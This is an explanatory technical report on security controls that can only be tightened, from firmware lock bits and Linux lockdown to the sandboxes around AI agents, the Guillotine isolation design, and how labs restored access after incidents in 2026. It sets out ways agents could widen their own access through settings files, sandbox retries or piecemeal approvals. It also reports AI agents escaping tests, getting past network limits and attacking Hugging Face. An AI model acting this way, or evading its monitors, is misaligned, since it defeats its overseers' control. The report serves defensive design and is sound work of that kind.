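A lock does not protect against code that runs before it is set. In its older manual, Intel tells firmware writers to lock the feature-control register before they hand control to the operating system or to an option ROM, which is firmware stored on a plug-in device. At the end of 2014, the researcher Trammell Hudson showed on Apple's MacBooks that code on a malicious Thunderbolt accessory could run while the memory holding the computer's own firmware was still writable, and could replace that firmware. Every later start-up would then begin with the attacker's code, which could set the settings as the attacker wanted before locking them.

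Firmware may also fail to set the lock. In 2006 Loïc Duflot showed that on machines whose firmware had left system-management memory unlocked, a program with administrator rights could install its own routines there and escape the operating system's restrictions. Even a properly set lock blocks only the attacks its designers considered. In 2009 Duflot and, independently, Rafal Wojtczuk and Joanna Rutkowska described attacks that made the processor run altered copies of the protected routines from its cache, while the locked memory stayed intact. Intel added further registers to block these attacks.

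Sleep can also leave settings unlocked. When a computer sleeps, much of its hardware loses power and therefore its settings, including its locks, while the operating system stays in main memory. On waking, the firmware runs a shorter sequence than at a full start-up and has to restore every lock before the operating system continues. Pedro Vilaça reported in 2015 that some Macs woke with their firmware memory unlocked, although the same machines locked it at a normal start-up. Apple issued a fix the next month.

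Measured boot has had the same problem. Seunghun Han and colleagues found in 2018 that on some machines the TPM could wake from an abnormal sleep with its registers back at their starting values. Software could then submit the measurements of a clean start-up and produce a false record. The flaw was in the assumption that only a restart resets the registers, not in the mathematics of the hash.

Data-centre servers rarely sleep, but operators do reset single accelerators while the host keeps running. If the host's start-up code set a lock inside an accelerator, the reset could clear the lock without running that code again. A designer can avoid this by having the accelerator's firmware restore the lock after every kind of reset, before the accelerator accepts any commands.

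As with the traffic cap, an operator who controls the stored setting can change it and restart. On a server that trains AI models, this may disrupt little, because training programs regularly save their progress and a restart typically loses only the work since the last save. A start-up lock therefore only briefly delays the machine's owner, though it is a real barrier to an intruder who has taken over the operating system but cannot change the stored setting.

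A designer who distrusts the owner can at least make restarts visible. The signed statement from a current TPM includes a count of resets, so a verifier that checks regularly will notice a restart and can ask for a fresh record. The designer can also discourage restarts. In Petrie's 2024 proposal for chips that need licences, switching a chip off forfeits the rest of its current allowance of permitted work. Petrie chose this partly because keeping the allowance through a power cut would require rewritable memory that outsiders could not tamper with.

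### Changing what Secure Boot accepts

Secure Boot, the standard system of signature checks on PCs and many servers, controls which programs can run during start-up. The firmware keeps a list of certificates and programs it accepts and another list of those it has revoked, so it can block signed code that is later found to be flawed. It runs a boot program only if the first list covers the program and the second does not. The operating system can add to these lists while running, but the firmware accepts an addition only if the holder of an authorised key, usually Microsoft, has signed it. Additions take effect at the next start-up.

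The Secure Boot revocation list has limited space. In 2020, researchers disclosed a flaw called BootHole in GRUB, a boot loader used by most versions of Linux. According to the documentation of shim, the small program that starts GRUB under Secure Boot, the response added 3 certificates and 150 program fingerprints to the list, taking up about 10 of the 32 kilobytes typically available. Shim's developers then introduced generation numbers, so that a single entry could reject every version of a program below a given number, much as an anti-rollback counter does.

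Revocation can also stop legitimate machines from starting. In August 2024, Microsoft distributed a new minimum generation for Linux boot programs, intending to skip computers with both Windows and Linux installed. Its detection missed some of them, and Linux no longer started on those machines. With measured boot, the TPM records the Secure Boot lists, so a machine that releases its disk key only for the expected record may withhold the key after a legitimate revocation, as it would after tampering. After a revocation update in August 2022, some Windows computers prompted users for a disk-recovery key.

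These drawbacks help explain the success of BlackLotus, malware that takes over Windows machines during start-up. Criminals were selling it by October 2022, and the security company ESET reported in March 2023 that the malware could bypass Secure Boot on fully updated Windows 11 systems. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in January 2022 but had not revoked the old boot programs, so BlackLotus could bring its own copy of a vulnerable program that still had a valid Microsoft signature.

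Microsoft began to offer stronger mitigations in May 2023 and later revised them into four steps:

1. Add a certificate issued in 2023 to the accepted list.
2. Install a Windows boot manager signed under that certificate.
3. Revoke the 2011 certificate that covers the older boot managers.
4. Record a minimum version number, so that the machine also rejects newer boot managers that later prove faulty.

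An administrator has to replace the boot manager before revoking the 2011 certificate, or the machine will not start. The revocation also disables older installation discs, recovery drives and network start-up servers, so the administrator has to update these as well. Microsoft at first left the decision to the machines' owners, and in 2024 it said it would not start enforcing the revocation before January 2026.

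Microsoft warns that nobody can undo the mitigations on a device that continues to use Secure Boot, even by erasing the disk, because the lists are in the motherboard's memory. But an owner with access to the setup menu can turn Secure Boot off, and the firmware then ignores both lists. Many menus can also restore the factory lists, which may remove the revocation along with the 2023 certificate. Without that certificate, the new boot manager fails to start, and Microsoft provides a recovery tool. The mitigations are therefore nearly permanent against a remote attacker, but someone at the keyboard can undo them. Measured boot would expose the change to a verifier.

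The certificates Microsoft issued in 2011 last 15 years. The one that authorises changes to the lists and the one that covers boot programs from other companies, including shim, expired in June 2026. The certificate for the Windows boot manager expires in October 2026. Microsoft has been distributing replacements issued in 2023 through Windows updates, and many newer computers came with them installed.

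According to Microsoft's guidance, a machine that missed the replacement certificates still starts and receives ordinary Windows updates. Firmware generally does not check a certificate's expiry date when it verifies a boot program, partly because it has no trustworthy clock that early. However, the machine can no longer receive new revocations or fixes to the boot manager. It will also reject boot programs signed only under the new certificates, which will eventually affect Linux servers that need a newer shim. An attacker with an old, vulnerable boot program benefits, because the machine still accepts the program's signature after the old certificate expires and can no longer receive a revocation for it.

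Microsoft cannot repair every such machine alone. To replace the certificate that authorises list changes, it needs a signature from whoever holds the machine's platform key, normally the manufacturer. If the manufacturer has closed or no longer supports the model, the owner may have to install the new certificate through the setup menu, provided the menu allows it.

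## Operating-system switches that can only be tightened

A lock bit holds one value until the next reset. Operating systems offer more gradual controls, which software can tighten at any time but cannot loosen until a process ends or the machine restarts. An administrator can start a server with broad permissions, load its drivers and set up its network, and then remove the permissions the server no longer needs.

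These tighten-only switches share a rule. The system keeps a set of permitted actions, and each change replaces that set with its overlap with the new rule:

new permitted set = old permitted set ∩ actions the new rule allows

The symbol ∩ means intersection, the actions that belong to both sets. An intersection can remove actions but not add them, so the permitted set never grows. Suppose a program starts with no restrictions and applies three rules in turn. Port 443 carries encrypted web traffic, and port 22 carries remote logins.

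| Step | What the new rule allows | What the program may do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read anywhere; write in /work; connect to any port | Read anywhere; write in /work; connect to any port |
| 2 | Read in /work and /models; write anywhere; connect to port 443 | Read in /work and /models; write in /work; connect to port 443 |
| 3 | Read anywhere; write in /models; connect to ports 22 and 443 | Read in /work and /models; write nowhere; connect to port 443 |

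The second rule's permission to write anywhere has no effect, because the first rule already confines writing to /work. After the third rule the program cannot write at all, although each rule on its own allows writing somewhere. The order of the rules does not change the final result. An intruder who takes over the program gains no permissions by adding a rule. However, a programmer who combines reasonable rules can block legitimate work, and then has to restart the program to recover.

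Some systems instead use numbered levels, where each level forbids everything the one below it forbids, and more. The rule then means keeping the higher of two numbers.

### Securelevels

The BSD family of operating systems has had such security levels since the early 1990s. The kernel, the core program that controls the hardware, uses them to restrict root, the administrator account that can override ordinary file permissions. OpenBSD's *securelevel* manual page describes four levels.

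| Level | Name | What the kernel forbids |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Permanently insecure | Nothing extra; the system always behaves as at level 0 |
| 0 | Insecure | Nothing extra; the system uses this level during start-up and in single-user mode |
| 1 | Secure | Opening the devices that expose memory, writing directly to a disk in use, and removing the "immutable" and "append-only" flags from files |
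| 2 | Highly secure | Also writing directly to any disk, setting the clock backwards, and changing the firewall's rules |

The immutable flag stops even root from changing a file, and the append-only flag lets programs add to a log but not erase it. Root can raise the system's security level at any time, but once the system is in secure mode, only init, the process that starts all the others, can lower it. The kernel's built-in debugger could also change the level, so the manual includes instructions for turning it off at levels 1 and 2.

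FreeBSD's secure levels run from −1 to 3, and only a reboot lowers them, according to O'Reilly's *System Security Profiles and Kernel Security (securelevel)*. NetBSD has similar levels, according to its wiki page *kernel secure levels*. Its level 1 also stops anyone from loading or unloading kernel modules, which are pieces of code, often drivers, that an administrator can add to a running kernel.

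Critics object that root can usually edit the files that run at start-up. An intruder can add a command to one of them and reboot, and the command will run before the level rises. This was long the main criticism in FreeBSD's own FAQ. The level rises late because some start-up tasks are impossible at a higher one, so the administrator has to protect every file the machine uses before then. According to the FAQ, this was possible but would make maintenance miserable, since changing a configuration file would mean taking the machine down.

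The reply to critics is that the immutable flag can protect the start-up files, since root cannot remove it at level 1. NetBSD's *secmodel securelevel* agrees with the critics that the system's security depends on the kernel and every script that runs at level 0. It also warns that file flags at level 1 may not be enough, because an attacker might reach the same data through an overlapping disk partition. OpenBSD has a file, /etc/rc.securelevel, for commands that must run before the level changes, and an administrator who forgets to protect it gives attackers an easy way around the restrictions.

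FreeBSD's developers largely agreed with the critics. O'Reilly's *System Security Profiles and Kernel Security (Securelevels)*, from a guide to FreeBSD 6, reports that securelevels had proved ineffective and that the standard installation no longer offered them, although the system still supported them. Securelevels are easier to justify on a machine whose configuration rarely changes, and Beckhoff, which makes industrial computers, still documents them for its FreeBSD-based system. Even if an intruder can edit the start-up files, the machine has to reboot before the changes take effect, which interrupts service and may alert the operator.

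### Linux kernel lockdown

Linux has had a comparable switch, called lockdown, since version 5.4 in 2019. It prevents root from altering the kernel while it runs, though root can still administer the machine. Morris (2019), in *[GIT PULL][SECURITY] Kernel lockdown patches for v5.4*, describes two modes. Integrity mode disables features that let programs modify the kernel. Confidentiality mode also disables features that let programs extract secrets from kernel memory.

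According to the Linux man-pages' *kernel_lockdown(7)*, lockdown stops root from writing to memory through special device files, reaching hardware ports directly or changing the processor's internal registers. The kernel accepts only modules with a valid signature. It also blocks unencrypted hibernation, because that would copy the kernel to a disk where somebody could read or alter it. In confidentiality mode, root also loses several tools for tracing the kernel's activity, as Android's copy of the kernel code shows.

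The source file by Howells, a developer at Red Hat, implements the tighten-only rule in a few lines. A function stores the requested level only if it is higher than the current one, and otherwise returns an error. Root can therefore move from integrity to confidentiality by writing to a control file, but a request for "none" always fails. The level is an ordinary variable in kernel memory, so an attacker with a bug that allows writing there could reset it, though the same bug would not clear a hardware lock bit.

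Two other Linux settings, once turned on, stay on until the next restart. If root sets `kernel.modules_disabled` to 1, nobody can load or unload a module, signed or not, and nobody can set the value back to 0. The setting `kernel.kexec_load_disabled` does the same for kexec, which starts a new kernel without going back through the firmware. Matthew Garrett, a main developer of lockdown, pointed out in *Linux kernel lockdown and UEFI Secure Boot* (2018, writing as mjg59) that root could use kexec to get around other restrictions by changing the kernel's security policy.

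An administrator can load a replacement kernel for use after a crash and then disable further loading. The replacement stays available, but nobody can change it. Newer versions of Linux also have counters that limit how many more times anyone can load a kernel this way, and root can only lower them.

### The argument over Secure Boot

By April 2018, Linux distributions had been shipping versions of lockdown for about five years, but the main kernel still did not include it. Howells (2018), in *[GIT PULL] Kernel lockdown for secure boot* submitted a version that turned lockdown on automatically whenever a machine started with Secure Boot. The link to Secure Boot, more than the restrictions themselves, caused a long argument on the kernel's mailing list.

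Garrett argued that Secure Boot was pointless without lockdown, because an attacker with root access could run any code inside a signed kernel and use it to start an unsigned one. Most PCs accept the signatures of general Linux distributions, so an attacker could bring a signed kernel without lockdown to a machine that had never run Linux. Peter Jones, another developer, added that malware uses this method to survive restarts.

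Andy Lutomirski asked what attack the link would prevent, since an intruder with root access can already read the disk, add accounts and change the programs that run at start-up. He thought verifying the whole system image, which does not require lockdown, was a better defence. He also wanted to separate the ban on modifying the kernel from the ban on reading its memory, because the second would hamper debugging. Howells replied that an intruder who read the memory could steal the disk-encryption key. Lutomirski answered that an intruder with root access could read the decrypted files anyway.

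Kees Cook, who worked on Google's Chrome OS, wanted lockdown for a system that verified its start-up without the PC standard. His use case was a reason to accept lockdown, but it weakened the case for tying the feature to Secure Boot. Linus Torvalds, who decides what enters the main kernel, objected strongly to the link and called the two features "entirely orthogonal" (Torvalds, 2018). In another message, he argued that many kernel developers turn Secure Boot off, so they would not discover what lockdown broke.

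In reply, Garrett (2018) considered the four combinations of lockdown and Secure Boot. With both off, there is no security guarantee. With only lockdown on, an intruder can replace the kernel on disk and reboot, much as critics of securelevels had described. With only Secure Boot on, an intruder can alter the kernel after it starts. Garrett concluded that it made sense only to have both on or both off.

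He also gave a practical reason for linking lockdown to Secure Boot. Lockdown stopped some hardware and software from working, and distributions told affected users to disable Secure Boot. With the two linked, a user could switch both off with one command and a few prompts at the next restart. Without the link, the distribution would have to supply a second kernel. Torvalds was angry that nobody had explained this earlier and said that the explanation would have made the link "much more palatable", according to LWN's *Kernel lockdown locked out — for now*.

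LWN also reported a middle position, that lockdown has some value even without Secure Boot because a remote attacker may find it hard to tamper with start-up files and force a reboot. Like a start-up lock, lockdown without Secure Boot helps against a remote attacker but not against the machine's owner.

The developers did not merge lockdown in 2018. By June 2019, the proposal had reached its 34th version and become a module separate from the rest of the kernel's security policy (Corbet, 2019, *Lockdown as a security module*). The version that Morris submitted in September 2019 no longer turned on automatically under Secure Boot. It also had separate modes for integrity and confidentiality, which met Lutomirski's other main objection. Torvalds (2019) reviewed the patches, found "nothing objectionable" and merged them on 28 September.

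Whoever builds or starts the main Linux kernel now decides whether to enable lockdown. Gentoo Wiki's *Kernel Lockdown* describes both lockdown modes as off by default on Gentoo, while other distributions may enable one under Secure Boot. The Linux manual page still describes lockdown as turning on automatically under Secure Boot, which is true of those distributions but not of the code that Torvalds merged. Garrett's later slides, *Why lock down the kernel*, attribute the dispute to a "conflation between security policy and boot policy".

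The 2018 proposal also had an optional key combination, SysRq+x, that lifted lockdown if someone typed it on a keyboard attached to the machine, but the list of patches merged in 2019 does not include it. An earlier draft, described in Linux Pro Magazine's *Zack's Kernel News*, offered a choice between a lockdown that the user could end and one that lasted until the next start-up.

Weimer (2019), in *[PATCH] tracefs*, was sceptical of such mechanisms. He wrote that developers intend lockdown to last until a reboot but then add a way to lift it sooner, and that a server has no meaningful check that a person is physically present. He also noted that general distributions cannot prevent downgrades. An intruder can therefore reboot into an older kernel that has a valid signature and perhaps a known flaw. Lockdown has no equivalent of the fuse counter that blocks old firmware.

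### Restrictions on a single process

Linux and OpenBSD also let a running program, or process, give up its own permissions without affecting the rest of the machine. Developers apply several of these restrictions to AI agents.

Seccomp filters limit system calls, the requests a process makes to the kernel, such as opening a file or a network connection. The process gives the kernel a small program that examines each call's number and arguments and decides whether to allow the call, return an error or kill the process, among other options. A process can add filters but not remove them. If it has several, the kernel runs them all and applies the strictest decision. Filters can't follow a pointer to a file name, so they can block all file opening but can't reliably distinguish one file from another.

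A filter can also hand a call to a supervising process, which can change its decisions over time while the filter stays in place. But the Linux manual warns against relying on the supervisor alone for security, because another thread can change a call's arguments in memory after the supervisor has checked them.

The no-new-privileges flag stops programs from gaining privileges when they start. On Linux, an ordinary user can start `sudo`, which runs with root's privileges so that it can check a password and carry out an administrative command. Once a process sets the flag, any such program it starts gets no extra privileges, and nobody can clear the flag from that process.

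Seccomp requires the no_new_privs flag unless the process already has administrative privileges. Without this requirement, a malicious user could install a filter that made the system call for dropping root privileges report success without doing anything. A program that started with root privileges would then keep them after trying to drop them. Tightening can therefore be unsafe, because a restriction imposed on a more privileged program can make it misbehave.

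Landlock, which Linux added in 2021, can distinguish files. A process names the kinds of access to restrict, lists the directories where they will still be allowed, and applies these rules to itself. On newer kernels, it can also restrict certain network connections this way. The process can add more layers of rules later, up to 16, and an action is possible only if every layer allows it, as in the worked example. Landlock doesn't restrict kinds of access that the process did not name. It also doesn't close files that are already open, so a program must close sensitive files before it restricts itself.

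OpenBSD's pledge uses short words for groups of permissions, including "rpath" for reading files and "inet" for internet connections. A program first opens what it needs, then calls pledge to limit itself to certain groups. Later calls can remove groups but not restore them. By default, the kernel kills a process that attempts an operation outside its remaining groups.

A restriction would be little use if a process could escape it by starting another process. The table distinguishes between a child process, which starts as a copy of its parent, and a new program that replaces the old one in the same process.

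| Restriction | Does a child process inherit it? | Does it continue when the process runs a new program? | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seccomp filters | Yes | Yes | When the process exits |
| No-new-privileges | Yes | Yes | When the process exits |
| Landlock | Yes | Yes | When the process exits |
| Pledge | Yes | Only if the process set promises for the new program | When the process exits, or when it runs a new program without such promises |

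A child keeps its restrictions after its parent exits. On OpenBSD, however, a process whose pledge includes "exec" may start a new program that runs with no pledge, unless the process specified promises for that program beforehand. Pledge mainly limits the damage from a bug in a cooperative program, and a designer who wants to contain everything the program starts has to set those promises too.

None of these mechanisms restricts the service manager that launches the process. An administrator can edit the launch settings and restart the service, which starts a new process with looser rules within seconds and without a reboot. A restricted process that can still send requests to an unrestricted one may also be able to act through it.

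### Debugging, drivers and urgent patches

Lockdown's confidentiality mode interferes most with debugging, because it disables tracing tools that engineers use to find out why a server is slow or crashes. An early draft also disabled all of BPF, which lets users run small programs inside the kernel and which networking tools depend on, because BPF's maintainer ruled out checking each attempt to read memory. In 2020 Garrett, writing as mjg59, advised general distributions to enable only integrity mode because confidentiality mode took too much functionality away from users.

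Tightening these switches can stop some drivers from loading or working. If an administrator disables module loading at the end of start-up, a newly attached device may not work until the next restart. Under lockdown, a driver can still load late, but only if it is signed with a key that the kernel accepts. This matters for AI servers because distributors often supply NVIDIA's driver separately from the kernel. On NetBSD, some older graphics drivers do not work above level 0, according to the project's wiki. Beckhoff recommends a setting that delays the rise to level 1 for machines whose start-up scripts need actions that level 1 forbids.

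An urgent security patch usually requires a new kernel and a restart. Live patching avoids this by redirecting calls from a faulty function to a corrected copy while the kernel runs. Lockdown is meant to prevent changes to the running kernel, but its designers deliberately allowed signed modules. Linux delivers live patches as signed modules. An early draft of lockdown would have disabled the kernel's function tracer, which live patching uses to redirect the calls. The merged version restricts only users' access to tracing, and only in confidentiality mode.

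The holder of an accepted signing key can therefore change any part of a locked-down kernel, including the lockdown level, without a restart. On a standard distribution, the distributor usually holds this key, but an owner who builds the kernel can hold it instead. An administrator can remove this power by disabling all module loading, but that also blocks live patches, so a fix for a serious kernel flaw has to wait for a restart.

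## Controls around a running AI system

Limits on a process work best when its author knows in advance what it will need, and an AI agent's needs are harder to predict. An agent consists of a language model and a program that runs the commands the model writes. The program returns each result to the model, which then writes the next command. A user may approve each step or leave the agent alone for hours. Because the model only produces text, operators put the controls around the program that runs its commands, in an enclosure called a sandbox.

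### What a sandbox controls

File rules list the directories where the agent's commands may read or write. Process rules set the account those commands run under and limit their requests to the kernel, often with seccomp filters. Network rules list the sites the agent may contact. A proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays the agent's traffic, usually enforces these rules. Tool rules cover the functions the agent can call, such as web search or a link to a company database. Credential rules cover the passwords and access tokens that let the agent act on other systems in someone's name.

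A sandbox needs both file and network limits, because a gap in one can defeat the other. Anthropic explains that a compromised agent with no network limits could send out a user's login keys, while one with no file limits could escape the sandbox and gain network access. Prompt injection can compromise an agent while it is running. In this attack, somebody hides instructions in a web page or file, and the agent follows them when it reads the text.

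An operator can also let an agent use a credential without showing it to the agent. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a user can "mask" an access token. The agent's commands then receive only a placeholder, and the proxy inserts the real token into requests to approved sites. A stolen placeholder would not work elsewhere. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to insert the token, so the user must trust it with everything the commands send.

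### What three products fix, and when

NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* describes OpenShell, a sandbox that can hold agents from different companies. OpenShell fixes the file and process rules when the operator creates the sandbox. To change them, the operator has to destroy the sandbox and create another. The operator can change the network rules at any time without a restart.

This division fits how the rules are enforced. OpenShell enforces file rules with Landlock, whose restrictions a process cannot loosen once they apply, whereas a proxy can start using a new list. But an operator cannot tighten the fixed rules on a running sandbox either, so one who notices that an agent can read too many files has to end the session to correct the mistake.

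OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two controls on the company's programming agent, Codex. The sandbox mode limits what commands can do, and the approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask for approval. On a user's own machine, the usual mode lets commands write only in the current project and gives them no network access. Users can switch modes during a session, including to full access, but an administrator can limit which modes they can choose. OpenAI allows its own staff to use only the two modes that keep the sandbox on.

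The cloud version of Codex works in two phases. During setup, it can use the network to install software and can read any secrets the user has supplied. It then removes the secrets and starts the agent, which has no network access unless the user has enabled it for that environment. This sequence is similar to the one on a BSD server that loads its drivers and then raises its security level.

Claude Code applies its sandbox to each shell command separately. According to Anthropic, if a user edits the list of permitted directories during a session, the next command runs under the new list. The sandbox can therefore be strict for a single command while the session remains adjustable. Claude Code starts the commands from outside the sandbox, much as a service manager can restart a restricted process with looser rules.

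| Product | Rule | When it becomes fixed | Who may relax it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenShell | Files and processes | When the operator creates the sandbox | Nobody in that sandbox; the operator can create another |
| OpenShell | Network destinations | Never | The operator, unless a global policy applies |
| Codex on a user's machine | Sandbox mode | Never | The user, within the administrator's limits |
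| Codex in the cloud | Access to secrets | At the end of setup | Nobody during the agent phase |
| Claude Code | Files that commands can reach | At the start of each command | The user, for the next command |
| Claude Code | Network destinations | Never | The user, unless the administrator locks the list |
| Claude Code | Blocked credentials | At the start of each command | Whoever controls the settings file that contains the block |

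The last row is a tighten-only rule shared among several parties. A company, a user and a project can each have a settings file that adds credentials to the blocked list, but none can remove another's entry. Claude Code also combines lists of permitted directories, but this can loosen the control, because a developer can add directories that the company left out unless an administrator prevents it.

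The products also differ in what happens when the sandbox fails. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. If a user turns it on and it cannot start, perhaps because a software package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it. An administrator can change this fail-open default so that the program exits instead. OpenShell offers a similar choice for Landlock. Under one setting, it uses whatever protection the machine's kernel supports. Under the other, it does not start the sandbox if the required protection is missing.

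### Broad permissions or short sessions

Operators can reasonably object that nobody knows at the start what an agent will need. An agent asked to repair a failing program may have to download a software library, read a file in another directory or consult documentation on an unfamiliar site. If the rules cannot change, one missing permission may end the session and waste an hour of work. After this happens twice, a developer may well grant access to the whole home directory and every website, and that access will last the entire session.

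An operator can start an adjustable sandbox with strict rules and loosen them only where necessary, as NVIDIA recommends for OpenShell. Each sandbox initially blocks every connection that its policy does not allow, and a log records the destination of each blocked connection and the program that attempted it. The operator can then approve legitimate connections while the agent keeps working.

Sessions can be short and narrow. For example, the developer could split the repair into three sessions. The first downloads the library and can contact only the site that distributes it. The second edits and tests the program with no network access. The third has the credential for submitting the finished work but cannot run the new code. The rules stay fixed throughout each session, and no session has all the permissions. Codex's cloud version already separates installation from the agent's work in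 this way.

Claude Code can grant permission for an even shorter time. In its auto mode, a separate model called a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. The agent names the sites a command needs, and the classifier reviews them together with the command. Approval gives that one command access to those sites until it finishes. This answers most of the objection, but it replaces a fixed rule with a series of decisions, and the classifier can get any of them wrong.

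Some work cannot be split between a session with network access and a session with private data. An agent that checks private customer records against live websites needs both at once, and Anthropic warns that any outgoing network access can leak data the agent can read. Splitting also doesn't isolate the sessions completely, because files pass between them. A tampered library from the first session would still run in the second, though it could not send anything out without a network.

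Adjustable rules can loosen over a long session, because an operator has a reason to add a permission each time something fails but seldom a reason to remove one afterwards. Short sessions with fixed rules seem better for work that splits easily into separate tasks. For open-ended work, OpenShell's split between fixed and adjustable rules is a reasonable compromise, but it leaves the network list adjustable, and that list matters most if the main worry is theft.

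### Rules within the agent's reach

An adjustable rule is less secure if the agent can influence the adjustment, so designers have to consider what an agent could do to its own rules. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that some AI agents got past network restrictions during training or tests in 2026.

The most direct way for an agent to widen its own access would be to edit the settings file. Claude Code blocks sandboxed commands from writing to its settings. Users cannot exempt a single protected path, but they can turn off file isolation altogether. Anthropic warns that a command could then change the settings and widen its own access the next time it runs. Codex makes its configuration folder read-only to the agent in its usual mode.

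A downloaded project may also contain settings, possibly written by a stranger. Claude Code does not let these settings turn off file isolation. But before version 2.1.285, they could restore the agent's ability to retry blocked commands outside the sandbox, even if the user had disabled it, because they took precedence over the user's own settings.

These retries show that an agent can also influence its limits by asking. When the sandbox blocks a command, the agent may request permission to run it outside. Depending on the mode, the user or a classifier decides, or the command runs without approval. A strict setting removes this option. Codex can send such requests to a second AI agent for review, and if the review hits an error or times out, the action does not run.

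Whoever approves these requests usually sees one action at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that steps that each look acceptable can together lead to a result nobody would have approved. A reviewer who judges each request separately can therefore relax a control much further than intended.

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands. The agent's built-in file tools, which have separate permission rules, and any connected tool servers run outside it. An operator who wants a single boundary can run the whole program inside a container or a virtual machine.

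A rule that the operator can change may still reliably constrain the agent, but only if the agent cannot reach the stored rule or the program that enforces it, and cannot persuade the approver to loosen it. Fixing the rule for the session prevents the approver from loosening it, but the stored rule and the enforcing program still need protection.

### Guillotine's six levels

*GUILLOTINE* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes hardware that would physically prevent a model from altering the rules it runs under. A hypervisor, a program that supervises other software, would run on its own processor cores with its own memory, and the model's cores would have no wiring to that memory. To use a network, a disk or a GPU, the model would have to leave a request in a shared area, where the hypervisor could inspect it first.

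The hypervisor would also configure the memory of the model's cores so that the model could not create new executable code or alter existing code. This is meant to stop the model from rewriting its own program to become more capable. The hypervisor's cores would lock their own memory in the same way after loading their software. Like a lock bit, this protection allows changes during loading but not during operation. It does not stop a program already in memory from treating data as instructions, as a Python interpreter does when it runs a script, so a designer would also have to control which interpreters the model can use.

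Guillotine has six isolation levels. The paper gives no recovery times or prices, so the entries in the last column are inferred from what each level disconnects or destroys.

| Level | What happens | What recovery requires |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The model uses its normal inputs and outputs, under the hypervisor's supervision | Nothing |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts inputs or outputs, adds logging, or both | An order from the administrators; little or no lost work |
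| Severed | The model loses all its channels, but its cores stay on for inspection | An order from the administrators; interrupted requests have to run again |
| Offline | All cores lose power, and switches disconnect the cables without damaging them | Reconnecting the cables, restarting the machines and reloading the model |
| Decapitation | As offline, but the switches also damage the cables | Replacing the cables by hand, then restarting and reloading |
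| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the cores, cables and cooling | New equipment and possibly a new building |

The equipment can be recovered after any level up to and including decapitation, but not after immolation. Data is lost earlier, at the offline level, because ordinary memory loses its contents when the cores lose power, including unsaved work and any evidence of what the model was doing. The severed level preserves that evidence, so investigators have a reason to stop there if they trust the remaining barriers. Even immolation might not eliminate the model, because a copy of its weights could survive at another site.

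The hypervisor software can raise the isolation level by itself but cannot lower it. Lowering it requires an order from a separate control console and the agreement of more administrators than raising it does. A model that took over the hypervisor software therefore could not use it to lower its own isolation, though it might still cause an unnecessary shutdown. The paper's rule doesn't limit how far the software can raise the level. A cautious designer would probably set the limit at offline, since a false alarm there would cause downtime but no loss of equipment.

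The console and the hypervisor cores also exchange regular signals, called heartbeats. The system fails closed: if either side stops receiving heartbeats, it goes offline. A broken connection therefore halts the service even when the model has done nothing wrong. The heartbeats travel over dedicated wiring that the model's cores can't reach, which should prevent the model from forging or blocking them.

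Guillotine is a design from a workshop paper, with no reported implementation. It would need new processors. Mickens and colleagues also call for formal verification, a mathematical proof that the hypervisor's code behaves as specified, which they acknowledge takes a lot of work. The slowdown from inspecting every request has not been measured, and it could be large for a model that constantly exchanges data with GPUs.

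### Restoring access in stages

Laboratories' experience in 2026 gives some evidence of how developers relax controls on real systems after an incident. In July, OpenAI described an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. During limited use by staff, the model behaved in ways that earlier tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access to it.

Before restoring access, OpenAI built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. OpenAI also added a monitor that examines a session as a whole instead of judging each action separately. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can resume it if they find the alarm was false.

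OpenAI then recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The company restored limited internal access. Several weeks later, it reported no serious circumvention since restoring access and was adjusting the monitor to interrupt legitimate work less often.

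The replay is useful but limited evidence. OpenAI published no catch rate, and it notes that the model does not always repeat the same behaviour in a recreated situation, so a clean run may reflect chance as well as better safeguards. The later adjustment made the monitor less sensitive, which relaxes a control even if nobody grants the model a new permission.

In a second case, OpenAI restricted its models and then relaxed the restrictions in stages after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided separately whether each workload could resume. In mid-August, a significant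 number of workloads involving Astra, one of its upcoming models, were still waiting to move to more secure systems. The company gave safety research priority in the move.

OpenAI estimates that the added monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, so 1,000 accelerators running monitored models would need roughly another 200 for the monitors. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity becoming apparent. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

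That default favours safety, but an hour is long enough to steal a model's weights if the network has no other limits. At 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy one terabyte of weights more than four times. Monitoring of this kind can justify relaxing some controls, but it cannot replace a cap on outgoing traffic.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that the company adopted for its own tests after its models gained unauthorised access to real systems. When the classifier detects an attempt to escape a test environment, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic resumed its internal cybersecurity tests with this classifier in place, and resumed external tests once partners had adopted new security practices.

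Anthropic also paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. It had resumed most of this training by the end of August, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for human review and others needed a better classifier. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in use for longer.

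OpenAI paused its most advanced training again in September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that, before resuming, the company used teams of agents to look for ways out of its research environments and repaired the weaknesses they found. It resumed training and internal use on 1 October, with tighter network restrictions. Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the repairs when The Straits Times reported this in late October.

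## Licences that run out unless renewed

When OpenAI paused its own models, it knew where they were running and controlled the machines. A regulator who wants to stop a smuggled accelerator doesn't know where it is and doesn't control it.

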